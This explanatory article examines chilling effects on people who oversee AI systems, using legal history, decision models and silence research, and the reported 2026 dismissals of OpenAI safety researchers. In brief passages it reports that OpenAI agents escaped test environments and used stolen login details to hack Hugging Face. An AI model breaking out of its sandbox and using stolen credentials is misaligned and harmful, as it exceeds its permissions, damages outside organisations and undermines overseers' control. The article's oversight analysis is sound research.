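# Chilling effects on the people who oversee AI systems

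## Who oversees AI systems, and what a chilling effect is

Overseers of AI systems are people whose job or chosen task is to check, limit, overrule or report on an AI system or its developer. A chilling effect occurs when they hold back from legitimate acts because they fear a personal penalty, whether or not the penalty would ever come. For example, an evaluator might leave a worrying result out of a report for fear of losing their job, or a nurse might follow an AI system's advice against her own judgement because overruling it would count against her.

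In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, faced such a penalty. He could keep nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned if he signed a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, or he could refuse and stay free to warn the public about the technology he had helped build. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he refused and that OpenAI backed down in response to press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help to them because it protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. If Kokotajlo had signed and kept quiet, hardly anyone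 outside the company would have known about the choice he faced.

### The five groups of overseers

Overseers differ in who pays them and in what they can do about a fault once they have found it.

| Group | Who they are | What they can do | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff evaluators | Employees of a developer who test its models for faults and dangerous abilities | Report to managers; advise delaying or blocking a release | Job, equity, standing with colleagues, later work in a small industry |
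| Red-teamers | People who attack or misuse an AI system on purpose to find its faults | Report to the developer; publish, if no contract forbids it | Contract, account access, legal safety |
| Auditors | Outside people or bodies that examine a developer's systems or practices and report a judgement to others | Publish a finding; withhold approval | The next contract, access to models, reputation |
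| Operators | People who work with an AI system in use and have the power to overrule or stop it | Overrule or stop the system | Performance ratings, job, protection from blame if the override proves wrong |
| Government examiners | Officials who test models or inspect developers | Report to regulators or ministers; in some agencies, order changes | Post, budget, developers' cooperation, a later career in industry |

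The groups overlap, most of all among red-teamers. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. Six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, and others worked for independent red-teaming firms or on government projects. More than half had under a year's experience. The sample is small and comes from one country, but it shows how junior red-teamers can be. *Organization Matters* also cites earlier research on responsible-AI teams, where product deadlines and reorganisations made raising an ethical concern "a personal liability", particularly for workers from marginalised backgrounds. Contract work adds to the risk. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on red-teamers' mental health, lists insecure contracts, thin healthcare benefits and a lack of open discussion, possibly due to non-disclosure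 agreements, among the obstacles to safe working conditions in red-teaming and similar jobs.

Auditors do not report to anyone at the developer, and their credibility depends on that independence. Yet many people qualified to audit the most advanced models own shares in the companies that build them, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, so the paper recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing bodies and the companies they audit.

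The losses people suffer in practice are easier to measure for those who reported something than for anyone else. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that reporting harmed the whistleblower's career prospects in 43 to 57 per cent of cases, and that four of the 30 received death threats. More than nine in ten were insiders, and only 13 per cent reported anonymously. Because everyone in the sample spoke up, these figures don't show how many people kept quiet to avoid such harm.

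### From free-speech law to AI testing

The term "chilling effect" comes from American free-speech law. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces it to a 1951 article by the law professor Paul Freund, after which the US Supreme Court took up the idea in cases about anti-communist measures. Some of these cases concerned people at work. The Court struck down a loyalty oath for public employees in *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952) and a similar oath for Washington State employees in *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964). The First Amendment Encyclopedia gives the Washington oath as an early example of the doctrine.

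The best-known statement of the idea comes from a libel case, *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). Justice William Brennan wrote that if critics of officials had to guarantee the truth of every factual claim or pay damages, even those who were right might keep quiet, because they doubted they could prove the claim in court or feared the cost of doing so. Such critics "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than the law requires. The word "chill" has since spread through the case law. In *Chill*, Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026) counted 839 Supreme Court cases that mention speech and the First Amendment, and the word appears in 110 of them.

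Frederick Schauer turned this judicial habit into a theory in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), which treats a chill as a form of deterrence and its study as a branch of decision theory. A person considering an act estimates the chance and size of a penalty, and abstains if the risk is too great. Vague rules raise the estimate, but some risk remains even when the rules are clear, because a court may mistakenly punish a lawful act and even a defendant who wins has to pay for the defence.

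Much the same reasoning applies at an AI company. Suppose an evaluator is 95 per cent sure that her contract allows her to send a finding to a regulator, and that being wrong would cost her $400,000 in salary, equity and legal fees. The expected cost of reporting is $20,000. She bears it alone, while most of the benefit of a good warning goes to strangers. A cautious person could stay silent even if the risk of being wrong were far below 5 per cent.

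Schauer also separated chilling from deterrence that the law intends. A penalty that stops people from doing wrong is "benign deterrence", and only the loss of legitimate activity counts as a chill. One confidentiality rule can produce both. A ban on sharing test results outside the company may stop one employee from posting instructions for a biological weapon that a model produced under testing, and stop another from telling a regulator that managers cut the tests short. Both employees may fear the rule equally, so whether it has a chilling effect depends on what each person held back and whether they had good grounds for disclosing it. Companies and their staff will often disagree about that, especially when a document contains both a warning and a trade secret.

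Penney accepts that fear of legal harm can silence people but finds Schauer's account too narrow. On Penney's view, people who are unsure how to act conform to what others around them seem to approve of. A chill therefore changes what people say as well as how much they say. This matters for overseers, whose work usually ends in a written judgement. An evaluator under pressure may still deliver the report on time, but change "serious" to "moderate" and move the worst example to an appendix. Self-censorship therefore includes softening, withholding or not writing down a finding that one believes to be sound.

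Moving the term from courts to workplaces required a further step, because the First Amendment restrains the government but largely does not restrain private employers. Youn (2013) examined the difficulty that arises when speakers fear harm from private actors rather than the state. European law has been less strict about the source of the harm. A factsheet by Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) cites a judgment against Turkey in which the European Court of Human Rights named possible interference "by the authorities or by private parties" as a threat to opinion on public matters. For AI testing, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, used "chilling effects" to describe how missing protections and unclear norms discourage important research.

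A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses such protections for AI companies and notes that they generally cover employees. An independent red-teamer is not an employee, so she is in a weak position if a company closes her account. A safe harbour may suit her better. This is a promise or rule that people who follow stated conditions will face no penalty.

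### Voice, exit and deference

What an overseer does about a concern depends on the alternatives. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to put things right, which he called voice. He described loyalty as the attachment that leads people to delay leaving and try voice first.

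For an overseer, voice means raising a concern with someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation. This includes a memo to a safety committee or a report to a regulator, but not a complaint to a friend. Exit, such as an evaluator's resignation, is a clear signal only if somebody learns the reason for it, whereas a shop can see lost customers in its sales even if they never explain why they left. Quiet exit is leaving an oversight role because of a concern without telling anyone who could act on it. The organisation then loses the person most troubled by the problem and may assume they left for a better offer.

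Hirschman's pair, exit and voice, leaves out deference, which means staying and accepting a system's output or a superior's decision against one's own judgement. It differs from loyalty, because a loyal employee may argue harder than anyone. Deference is the main risk for operators, who make oversight decisions one at a time, often within seconds and with the system's recommendation already on the screen. A person can also combine these responses, for example by raising a mild version of a concern, deferring when a manager rejects it, and leaving quietly a year later.

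Retaliation means penalizing someone for raising a concern. Penalties range from dismissal to lost access or exclusion from interesting work, and most disputes begin over whether the concern was the reason for the penalty. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and the researchers called it punishment for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is right, a dismissal can frighten colleagues if they cannot tell which conduct led to it.

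Speaking up can also fail without any retaliation. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives ignored them, and months later the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Colleagues who see a warning ignored may decide that giving another is not worth even a small risk. Psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can speak up or admit error without punishment, therefore removes fear of retaliation as a reason for silence, but people may still stay silent because they expect to be ignored.

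### Why silence is hard to measure

An incident log contains only the concerns that people raised. The number of reports is roughly the number of problems that overseers notice multiplied by the share they report, and an outsider sees only the product. If staff at one laboratory notice 40 serious problems in a year and report a tenth of them, the log contains four reports. It would also contain four if staff at another laboratory noticed four problems and reported them all. If the staff at the first laboratory stopped being afraid to report problems, their reports would rise tenfold with no change in the systems they test. A sudden increase in reports can therefore be a good sign, and a low number can mean either that there are few problems or that staff are afraid to report them.

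American courts have faced the same difficulty when plaintiffs try to prove a chilling effect. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people who said that army surveillance had inhibited their speech lost because the Supreme Court would not accept a merely "subjective" chill in place of a specific harm. Lawyers and journalists who feared interception of their calls lost on similar grounds in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). They could not show that the government had listened to them, because the agency does not tell the people it monitors. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky object that the Court overlooked the actual injury, which was the conversations the plaintiffs had stopped having. Their objection is persuasive about the harm, but it does not provide a way to count conversations that never took place or to tell a sincere claim of fear from a convenient one.

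Scholars have not supplied the missing evidence. Penney describes the conventional theory as empirically weak and cites the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick, who surveyed the case law and scholarship and called the evidence behind many claims of chill "flimsy". Townend, writing on English defamation law, attributed part of the problem to a lack of information about unreported cases and out-of-court settlements. Departures from AI companies can also stay hidden when a settlement includes a promise of confidentiality. Surveys give better evidence of what people withheld, but the people with the most to fear also have the most reason not to answer.

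Researchers can also compare what people do before and after an event that changes how afraid they are. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* recounts how Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass online surveillance gave Penney a chance to study its effects without designing a laboratory experiment, by examining how people's use of Wikipedia changed. Oversight work leaves similar records. A researcher could compare drafts of evaluation reports with the final versions, or count how often operators overrule a system before and after a colleague is disciplined for doing so. A fall in overrides could also mean that the system had improved, so someone would have to check whether the accepted outputs were right. The drafts and logs belong to the companies and agencies whose staff may be afraid, and outsiders can seldom see them.

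## How a perceived personal risk becomes silence

An overseer who finds a fault can weigh what a warning might achieve against what it might cost her. In its simplest form the choice is a comparison of two expected values. She speaks if

p × V > r × L

where p is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, V is the value she puts on that change, r is the chance of retaliation as she perceives it, and L is what she would lose. V is a sum of money only so that the two sides are comparable. It is the most she would give up to have the fault put right.

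Suppose an evaluator could lose $2 million to retaliation, roughly the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose at OpenAI, and her warning has a 10 per cent chance of bringing about a change. If she puts the risk of retaliation at 5 per cent, her expected loss is $100,000, so she speaks only if the change is worth more than $1 million to her. If she puts the risk at 20 per cent, her expected loss is $400,000 and the change has to be worth more than $4 million, even though the fault is just as serious. The first warnings to disappear are about moderately serious problems, which people would report if it were safe but would not risk a career for.

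A lower chance of success has the same effect as a higher risk. Someone who sees a 20 per cent risk and a 10 per cent chance of success needs the same $4 million as a colleague who sees a 5 per cent risk and a 2.5 per cent chance. An outsider sees only that both keep quiet, though the first is mostly afraid and the second mostly thinks speaking up is pointless.

The rule treats a ruinous loss as just a larger number, although most people would want better odds before risking most of their savings. It also ignores the costs of silence, such as a bad conscience or blame if the fault comes to light. An operator's main fear may be blame for an override that proves wrong. Finally, r is a belief, so staff can be afraid of a company that has never punished anyone.

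### When several people know

Often more than one person notices a fault in an AI system, and each of them can hope that somebody else will take the risk of reporting it. More witnesses therefore don't necessarily make a report more likely. Diekmann (1985) modeled this problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

Suppose N people see the same fault and one report is enough. Each gains U if anyone reports, and whoever reports loses K. Let k = K/U be the ratio of loss to gain, and assume it is below 1. Nobody knows what the others will do, and each stays silent with probability q. A witness who reports gets U − K for certain, while one who stays silent gets U unless the other N − 1 are silent too, which is worth U × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better choice. So q^(N−1) = k, and the chance that all N stay silent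 is k^(N/(N−1)).

| Witnesses | Chance that nobody speaks, k = 0.5 | Chance that nobody speaks, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 5 | 42% | 76% |
| 10 | 46% | 78% |

A lone witness would always speak in both cases. With ten witnesses and k at 0.5, each speaks about 7 per cent of the time.

With the earlier figures, a small rise in perceived risk makes silence much more likely. If fixing the fault is worth $2 million to each witness and a report has a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected benefit of reporting, U, is $200,000. A 5 per cent risk of losing $2 million makes the expected loss, K, $100,000, so k, the ratio of K to U, is 0.5. If the perceived risk rises to 8 per cent, k becomes 0.8, and the chance that ten witnesses all keep quiet rises from 46 to 78 per cent. At 10 per cent, k reaches 1 and nobody has a reason to speak.

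These results depend on strong assumptions. The witnesses are identical, they choose at the same moment without talking, a second report adds nothing, and everyone who reports suffers the full consequences. Real evaluators differ in what they risk. One may have savings or another job offer, and a large group is more likely to include such a person. Experiments have not borne out the prediction that larger groups fail more often, and *Let George Do It*, a paper on the same game, notes that examples of large groups overcoming such problems are easy to find. However, Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that the chance of nobody acting still rises with group size even when only one of the volunteers has to do the job.

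Diekmann (1993) points out that the volunteer's dilemma has solutions in which one particular person volunteers and the rest rely on her, but a group usually needs some way to agree on who that will be. The group can also speak jointly. If ten evaluators agree to send a letter only if all ten sign, nobody can leave it to the others, because one refusal stops the letter. Ten signers may also be harder to punish and to ignore. If signing together cut the perceived risk from 5 to 2 per cent and raised the chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent, the value each person would need to place on the change to justify speaking up would fall from $1 million to about $133,000. But whoever asks the first colleague to sign reveals her own view.

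### Vague rules and wide margins

Overseers often cannot tell exactly what a contract or law allows. Schauer argued that this uncertainty makes people hold back from lawful acts. Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out when this happens by modelling someone who must choose how far to go before learning where a court will set the limit. Their working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, preceded their 1986 article.

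In one model of legal liability, uncertainty about the legal standard has two opposing effects. People who go too far may escape liability, which encourages them to take more risk. But extra caution also lowers their chance of being held liable at all, which encourages more caution than the law intends. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the penalty for a slight breach. If that penalty is large, people may stay well within the limit. If the penalty starts at zero and rises with the harm done, people in the model have no incentive to be overcautious.

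Suppose an evaluator wants to send a regulator seven pages of test results. Her contract limits how many she may send, but she does not know whether the limit is four, five, six or seven pages, and each is equally likely. Any breach costs her $400,000. Sending a fifth page carries a 25 per cent chance of breach and an expected cost of $100,000, so she probably stops at four, even though the limit is probably higher. If the penalty were instead $10,000 for each page over the limit, the fifth page would have an expected cost of $2,500, and she might well send it. An agreement that takes away all of an employee's equity for any breach works like the $400,000 penalty, because the employee loses as much for disclosing one sentence too many as for disclosing everything.

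Calfee and Craswell assumed that people care only about average gains and losses, so real employees who dread a large loss would probably keep an even wider margin. Their model also allows for the opposite reaction, since someone confident that nobody will identify her may disclose more than a clear rule would have allowed. Vague confidentiality terms could therefore lead a company's cautious staff to say too little and a few bold ones to leak.

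### How one dismissal changes everyone's estimate

Employees rarely know how often their employer retaliates, so they infer it from the few cases they hear about. Suppose staff think there is a 90 per cent chance that their company is tolerant and punishes 2 per cent of people who raise concerns, and a 10 per cent chance that it is punitive and punishes 30 per cent. They would then put the overall risk of punishment at about 5 per cent. Now suppose a colleague raises a concern and loses her job for it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, everyone who hears about it would raise their estimate of the chance that the company is punitive to about 63 per cent, and of the risk of punishment to nearly 20 per cent. If punishment would cost an employee $2 million and speaking up has a 10 per cent chance of success, success would now have to be worth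 about $4 million to justify the risk, up from about $1 million before the firing.

The cause of a dismissal is often disputed. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is almost impossible to prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to remaining employees.

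If staff are unsure why someone was dismissed, the dismissal still raises their estimate of the risk, but by less. Suppose that one in twenty people who raise a concern would lose their job anyway, for unrelated reasons. The dismissal in the example then raises the estimated risk from 5 to about 12 per cent. Staff may overestimate the risk because they hear about dismissals but not about managers who thank an evaluator and fix the problem. They can also underestimate it, because subtler penalties, such as dull assignments, may go unnoticed by everyone but the person who gets them.

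People learn to keep quiet from what happens to colleagues who speak up. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about times when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. One woman at a financial services firm knew that a colleague had already complained to the boss and had been told to expect nothing more. She concluded that complaining would get her nowhere and only make her look bad.

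### Silence that others take for agreement

Silence also affects what people believe about each other. Imagine that eight evaluators meet to discuss a release and six privately think it should wait. If each doubter has a 10 per cent chance of saying so, there is a 53 per cent chance that nobody objects. If nobody does, each doubter sees that none of her seven colleagues objected and may conclude that she is alone, which makes her less likely to speak at the next meeting. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this kind of process the spiral of silence. People watch for signs of what the majority thinks, those who feel outnumbered hold back, and the apparent majority grows.

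Managers can misjudge what their staff think even if the staff do not misjudge one another. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken imagine a chief executive who comes to work with no clothes on. Employees compliment his outfit in public and talk about his nakedness behind closed doors. He takes the compliments as proof of his good taste. The staff know what their colleagues think, but the chief executive, who could do something about the problem, does not.

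The interviews by Milliken and colleagues are closer to this second pattern. Of the 34 people who had felt unable to raise something, 26 said that others at work knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable speaking up. The researchers counted these answers only if the person gave some basis for them, such as private remarks by co-workers. Telling staff that their colleagues share their doubts would therefore help in the meeting of eight evaluators, but less in a team that already discusses the problem over lunch.

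### What employees say about keeping quiet

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 part-time MBA students at a large urban university, for 25 to 45 minutes each. The students worked in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. They had most often kept quiet about the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 per cent mentioned, followed by problems with how the organisation worked, at 35 per cent. Twenty per cent had kept quiet about ethics or fairness.

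The interviewees could give several reasons.

| What they expected from speaking up | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| A negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Damaged relationships | 27.5% |
| No effect | 25% |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Harm to someone else | 20% |

In a sample of 40, these shares stand for 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8 people, so the ranking could easily differ in another group. Volunteers from MBA classes may also worry more than most people about promotion. The study is better evidence of which losses people fear than of how common each fear is. Participants worried at least as much about a bad reputation and cooler relations with colleagues as about formal punishment, and laws against dismissal do little to prevent those two losses, which can still stall a career. Milliken and colleagues suggest, as a speculative model, that someone labelled a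 troublemaker loses trust, then loses the cooperation she needs for her work, and finally performs worse.

They compare the decision to stay silent to an expected-utility calculation, much like the rule above, but add that this leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily recall things that confirm their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. In *Silenced by Fear*, Kish-Gephart, Detert and colleagues (2009) go further and argue that much silence involves no real calculation. Their paper synthesizes theory from psychology, neuroscience and other fields, and presents no new data. They sort silence by how intense the fear is and how much time a person has to respond. With intense fear and no time, people freeze. With intense fear and some time, or mild fear and little time, they fall back on a ready-made belief that speaking is dangerous. They can deliberately weigh the risks and benefits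 only when the fear is mild and they have ample time.

On this view, the decision rule may describe an evaluator who spends three weeks deciding whether to write to a regulator, but not the same evaluator when a vice-president asks a meeting if anyone objects. Kish-Gephart and colleagues also think evolution has probably made people quick to learn a fear of challenging those above them and slow to lose it, though this is the hardest part of their argument to check. If they are right, one bad experience could bring the fear back even in a team with good psychological safety.

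In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the ready-made beliefs people hold about speaking up at work. They first interviewed people at a large corporation, who held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. They then used surveys to check whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere and to measure five of them. The five were that speaking up harms a career, that a boss will take criticism of a project personally, that one needs solid data or a solution before speaking up, that one should not go over the boss's head, and that one should not embarrass the boss in public. People who held these beliefs more strongly were more often silent, even after the researchers accounted for other known influences.

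The belief that one needs solid data before speaking up matters most for AI testing. Early signs of a dangerous capability are usually weak, so an evaluator who waits for proof may not speak up until after the release. She may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, a summary for managers, quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that people sometimes experience reluctance to speak as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. A survey that asked only about fear of retaliation would miss evaluators who stay silent for this reason.

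### Conformity or fear of a penalty

Penney traces chilling effects to conformity more than to fear of a penalty. He cites research on criminal punishment that found deterrent effects to be "modest to negligible". Many people do not know the law well enough to weigh its penalties. He also cites the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, who ignored their legal rights over straying cattle and settled disputes by neighbourly custom, partly because they feared gossip.

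Penney's main comparative evidence is a 2017 online study that presented participants with three kinds of situation. A new law against some online speech chilled them least, monitoring by a government or company chilled them more, and a legal threat addressed to them personally chilled them most. Penney drew these results as a "chilling effects curve" that rises as the threat becomes more personal, and sees them as support for the conformity theory.

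However, the fear-of-penalty account predicts the same order, because a personal threat also makes a penalty seem more likely. The shape of the curve is weak evidence, since Penney fitted a quadratic to only three levels of threat, and a quadratic can pass through any three averages. Research on criminals also doesn't transfer easily to AI companies, because an evaluator who has signed a contract knows roughly how much equity she has and who could take it away. Penney himself accepts that deterrence plays a role where enforcement targets particular people, as it often does with overseers.

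Conformity better explains why people soften reports that nobody has threatened to punish. It also implies that a newcomer will list the weaknesses of a test if everyone else on the team routinely does, perhaps without needing any particular courage. On a team where nobody does this, a promise of legal protection may change little.

By changing one thing at a time, a company could test whether evaluators stay silent because they fear losing money or because they conform to their colleagues. It could guarantee their pay and equity while keeping their names on their reports. If they then reported more, fear of losing money had probably held them back. Or it could leave the penalties in place and tell evaluators truthfully how many colleagues had privately rated a finding as serious. If they then reported more, that would suggest conformity, though less clearly, because people may also feel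 safer once they know others agree.

### Telling fear from futility, loyalty and disagreement

People also keep quiet for reasons that have nothing to do with a penalty. Each reason should respond to a different change.

| Reason for silence | Private view of the finding | What should lead the person to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Serious | Protection of her job, pay and standing |
| Futility | Serious | Evidence that earlier warnings led to changes |
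| Loyalty | Serious | A way to report that spares colleagues or the company public harm |
| Honest disagreement | Minor, or already dealt with | New evidence about the fault |

Futility is the easiest reason for silence to confuse with fear, because the decision rule combines the two. Speaking up takes time and causes awkwardness even if nobody retaliates. Suppose an evaluator would pay $5,000 to avoid that, and sees a one in a thousand chance of achieving something she values at $1 million. Her expected gain is only $1,000, so she will stay silent even with perfect protection from retaliation. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes an experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. A sense of powerlessness played a key part in silence, though less so where supervisors were open to hearing from staff. But powerless people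 have reason both to fear their superiors and to doubt that they can change anything, so the finding does not separate fear from futility.

Asking people why they stayed silent doesn't always reveal their motives. Kish-Gephart and colleagues warn that after repeated frightening episodes, silence can become a habit that looks like resignation. Someone who says "why bother" may have stopped noticing that she is afraid. Loyalty is similarly hard to interpret, because an employee who says she wants to protect a colleague may also want to keep that colleague's goodwill.

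Honest disagreement is easier to check, provided evaluators privately write down how serious they think a finding is before they discuss it or learn what managers want. If their ratings are low, a mild report is no sign of a chill. If their ratings are high but the signed report is mild, they may have held back, or good counterarguments may have changed their minds. To tell which, they would have to rate the finding again in private afterwards.

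A company with many evaluation teams could test whether fear or futility keeps people quiet. It could guarantee some teams' pay and equity, promise others a written answer to every warning within two weeks, give some teams both, and leave the rest as they are. An increase in reports only with the guarantee would suggest fear, while an increase only with the answers would suggest futility. If reports rose only in teams that had both, either obstacle alone had been enough to keep people quiet. Someone independent would also have to judge whether the additional warnings were sound, because a team can produce more reports by lowering its standards.

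## Dismissals, leak investigations and self-censorship among AI company safety staff

Safety staff at AI companies are often the first people to see a fault in a new model, and they depend on one employer for their pay, their equity and their access to the systems they check. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who still disagree with the company about why.

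### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute followed an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. A swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack.

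Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during that investigation. Balesni also worked on it and was trying to get AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable, meaning people could still follow a model's reasoning closely enough to catch bad behaviour. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

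The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni on 1 October. A week later the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* sets out their version of events, and each of them added a shorter account on social media.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
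| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared company intellectual property, removed sensitive details from what he sent out, and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

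Korbak said on X that he was given the reason for his dismissal orally, without details or anything in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he also said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The three denied leaking material for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and said the article had damaged their work on monitorability. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

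OpenAI rejects this account. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company says a "thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini, without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting.

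The letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring outside auditors into the company, avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In a memo to staff on 7 October, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

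OpenAI has not publicly described the information it says each person mishandled, perhaps because doing so would reveal it or expose the company to a lawsuit. The three rely on conversations that outsiders have no record of. Both sides may be partly right. Someone can work in good faith during an unprecedented investigation and still break a rule about documents, and a manager can enforce that rule more strictly against a person whose outside contacts had become a nuisance.

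### Why colleagues may hold back even if the dismissals were fair

The researchers' argument about a chilling effect depends more on unclear rules than on their own innocence. If conduct that was normal a month earlier is now a reason for dismissal, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Colleagues who don't know what the three did can't learn what to avoid from their dismissals. They know only that three people on safety teams suddenly lost their jobs and that two of them had worked closely with outsiders.

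Suppose a researcher at OpenAI emails METR every week. She is 80 per cent sure that the company is right and that the three did something she would never do. She sees a 20 per cent chance that ordinary contact with evaluators has become grounds for dismissal, and in that case she would put her own risk of dismissal at 25 per cent a year. Her overall risk is therefore 5 per cent a year. If dismissal would cost her $2 million, emailing METR every week has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, most of which she can avoid by writing less often. She may do so even though she thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth.

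Some of the caution that follows a dismissal may be what Schauer called benign deterrence. OpenAI has good reason to want staff to stop passing confidential documents to outsiders without permission. A chilling effect begins when they also stop answering an evaluator's legitimate questions. OpenAI could reduce the chilling effect without weakening the benign deterrence by explaining which rule the three broke clearly enough for staff to follow it, while withholding the information itself.

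The letter alone does not prove that anyone kept quiet. Its authors wrote it about a week after losing their jobs, when they had reputations to defend, and they gave no number or example of colleagues who had done so. They may well have heard from frightened former colleagues, but the people who contact a dismissed friend are likely to be those most upset by the dismissal.

OpenAI holds records that would be better evidence, such as how often its researchers wrote to outside evaluators before and after 1 October, or how many concerns they raised internally. Even a sharp fall in messages to METR might not be a sign of self-censorship, because METR had published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August and had fewer questions left to ask. A fall among researchers who had nothing to do with that investigation would be stronger evidence.

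In a part of the letter that favours OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the week of the dismissals, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations. If they are right, any chilling effect they describe was new. People with a grievance had little reason to invent this praise, though it also made the change look worse.

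### Rules for talking to outside assessors

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November, announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's safety work from inside. One of the programme's written protocols sets rules for discussions with employees.

Under Apollo's terms, employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance may talk to Apollo's assessors. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

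Under a second rule, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to allow such public explanations an essential part of the project.

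These rules are an improvement for approved employees, who know that they may talk. An employee who is not on the list also knows where she stands, but speaking up is still risky because her employer will probably find out if she takes a concern to an assessor. The rules do have a purpose, since assessors who relied on casual remarks could publish something false or secret. Formal confirmation also means that a published finding need not rest on one employee's word. However, that confirmation has to come from the company, which the remark might embarrass.

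Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI may ask for redactions in the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version. A fault that an employee helps Transluce find could therefore reach people with authority over the company even if it is redacted from the public report.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak objected that the assessors would have less freedom than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The programme's rules for the four assessors also do not cover how researchers may deal with people at rival companies or other outside groups, so much of the October dispute remains unresolved. Balesni's work on monitorability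 depended on such contacts.

### Two more dismissals and an employee who stayed

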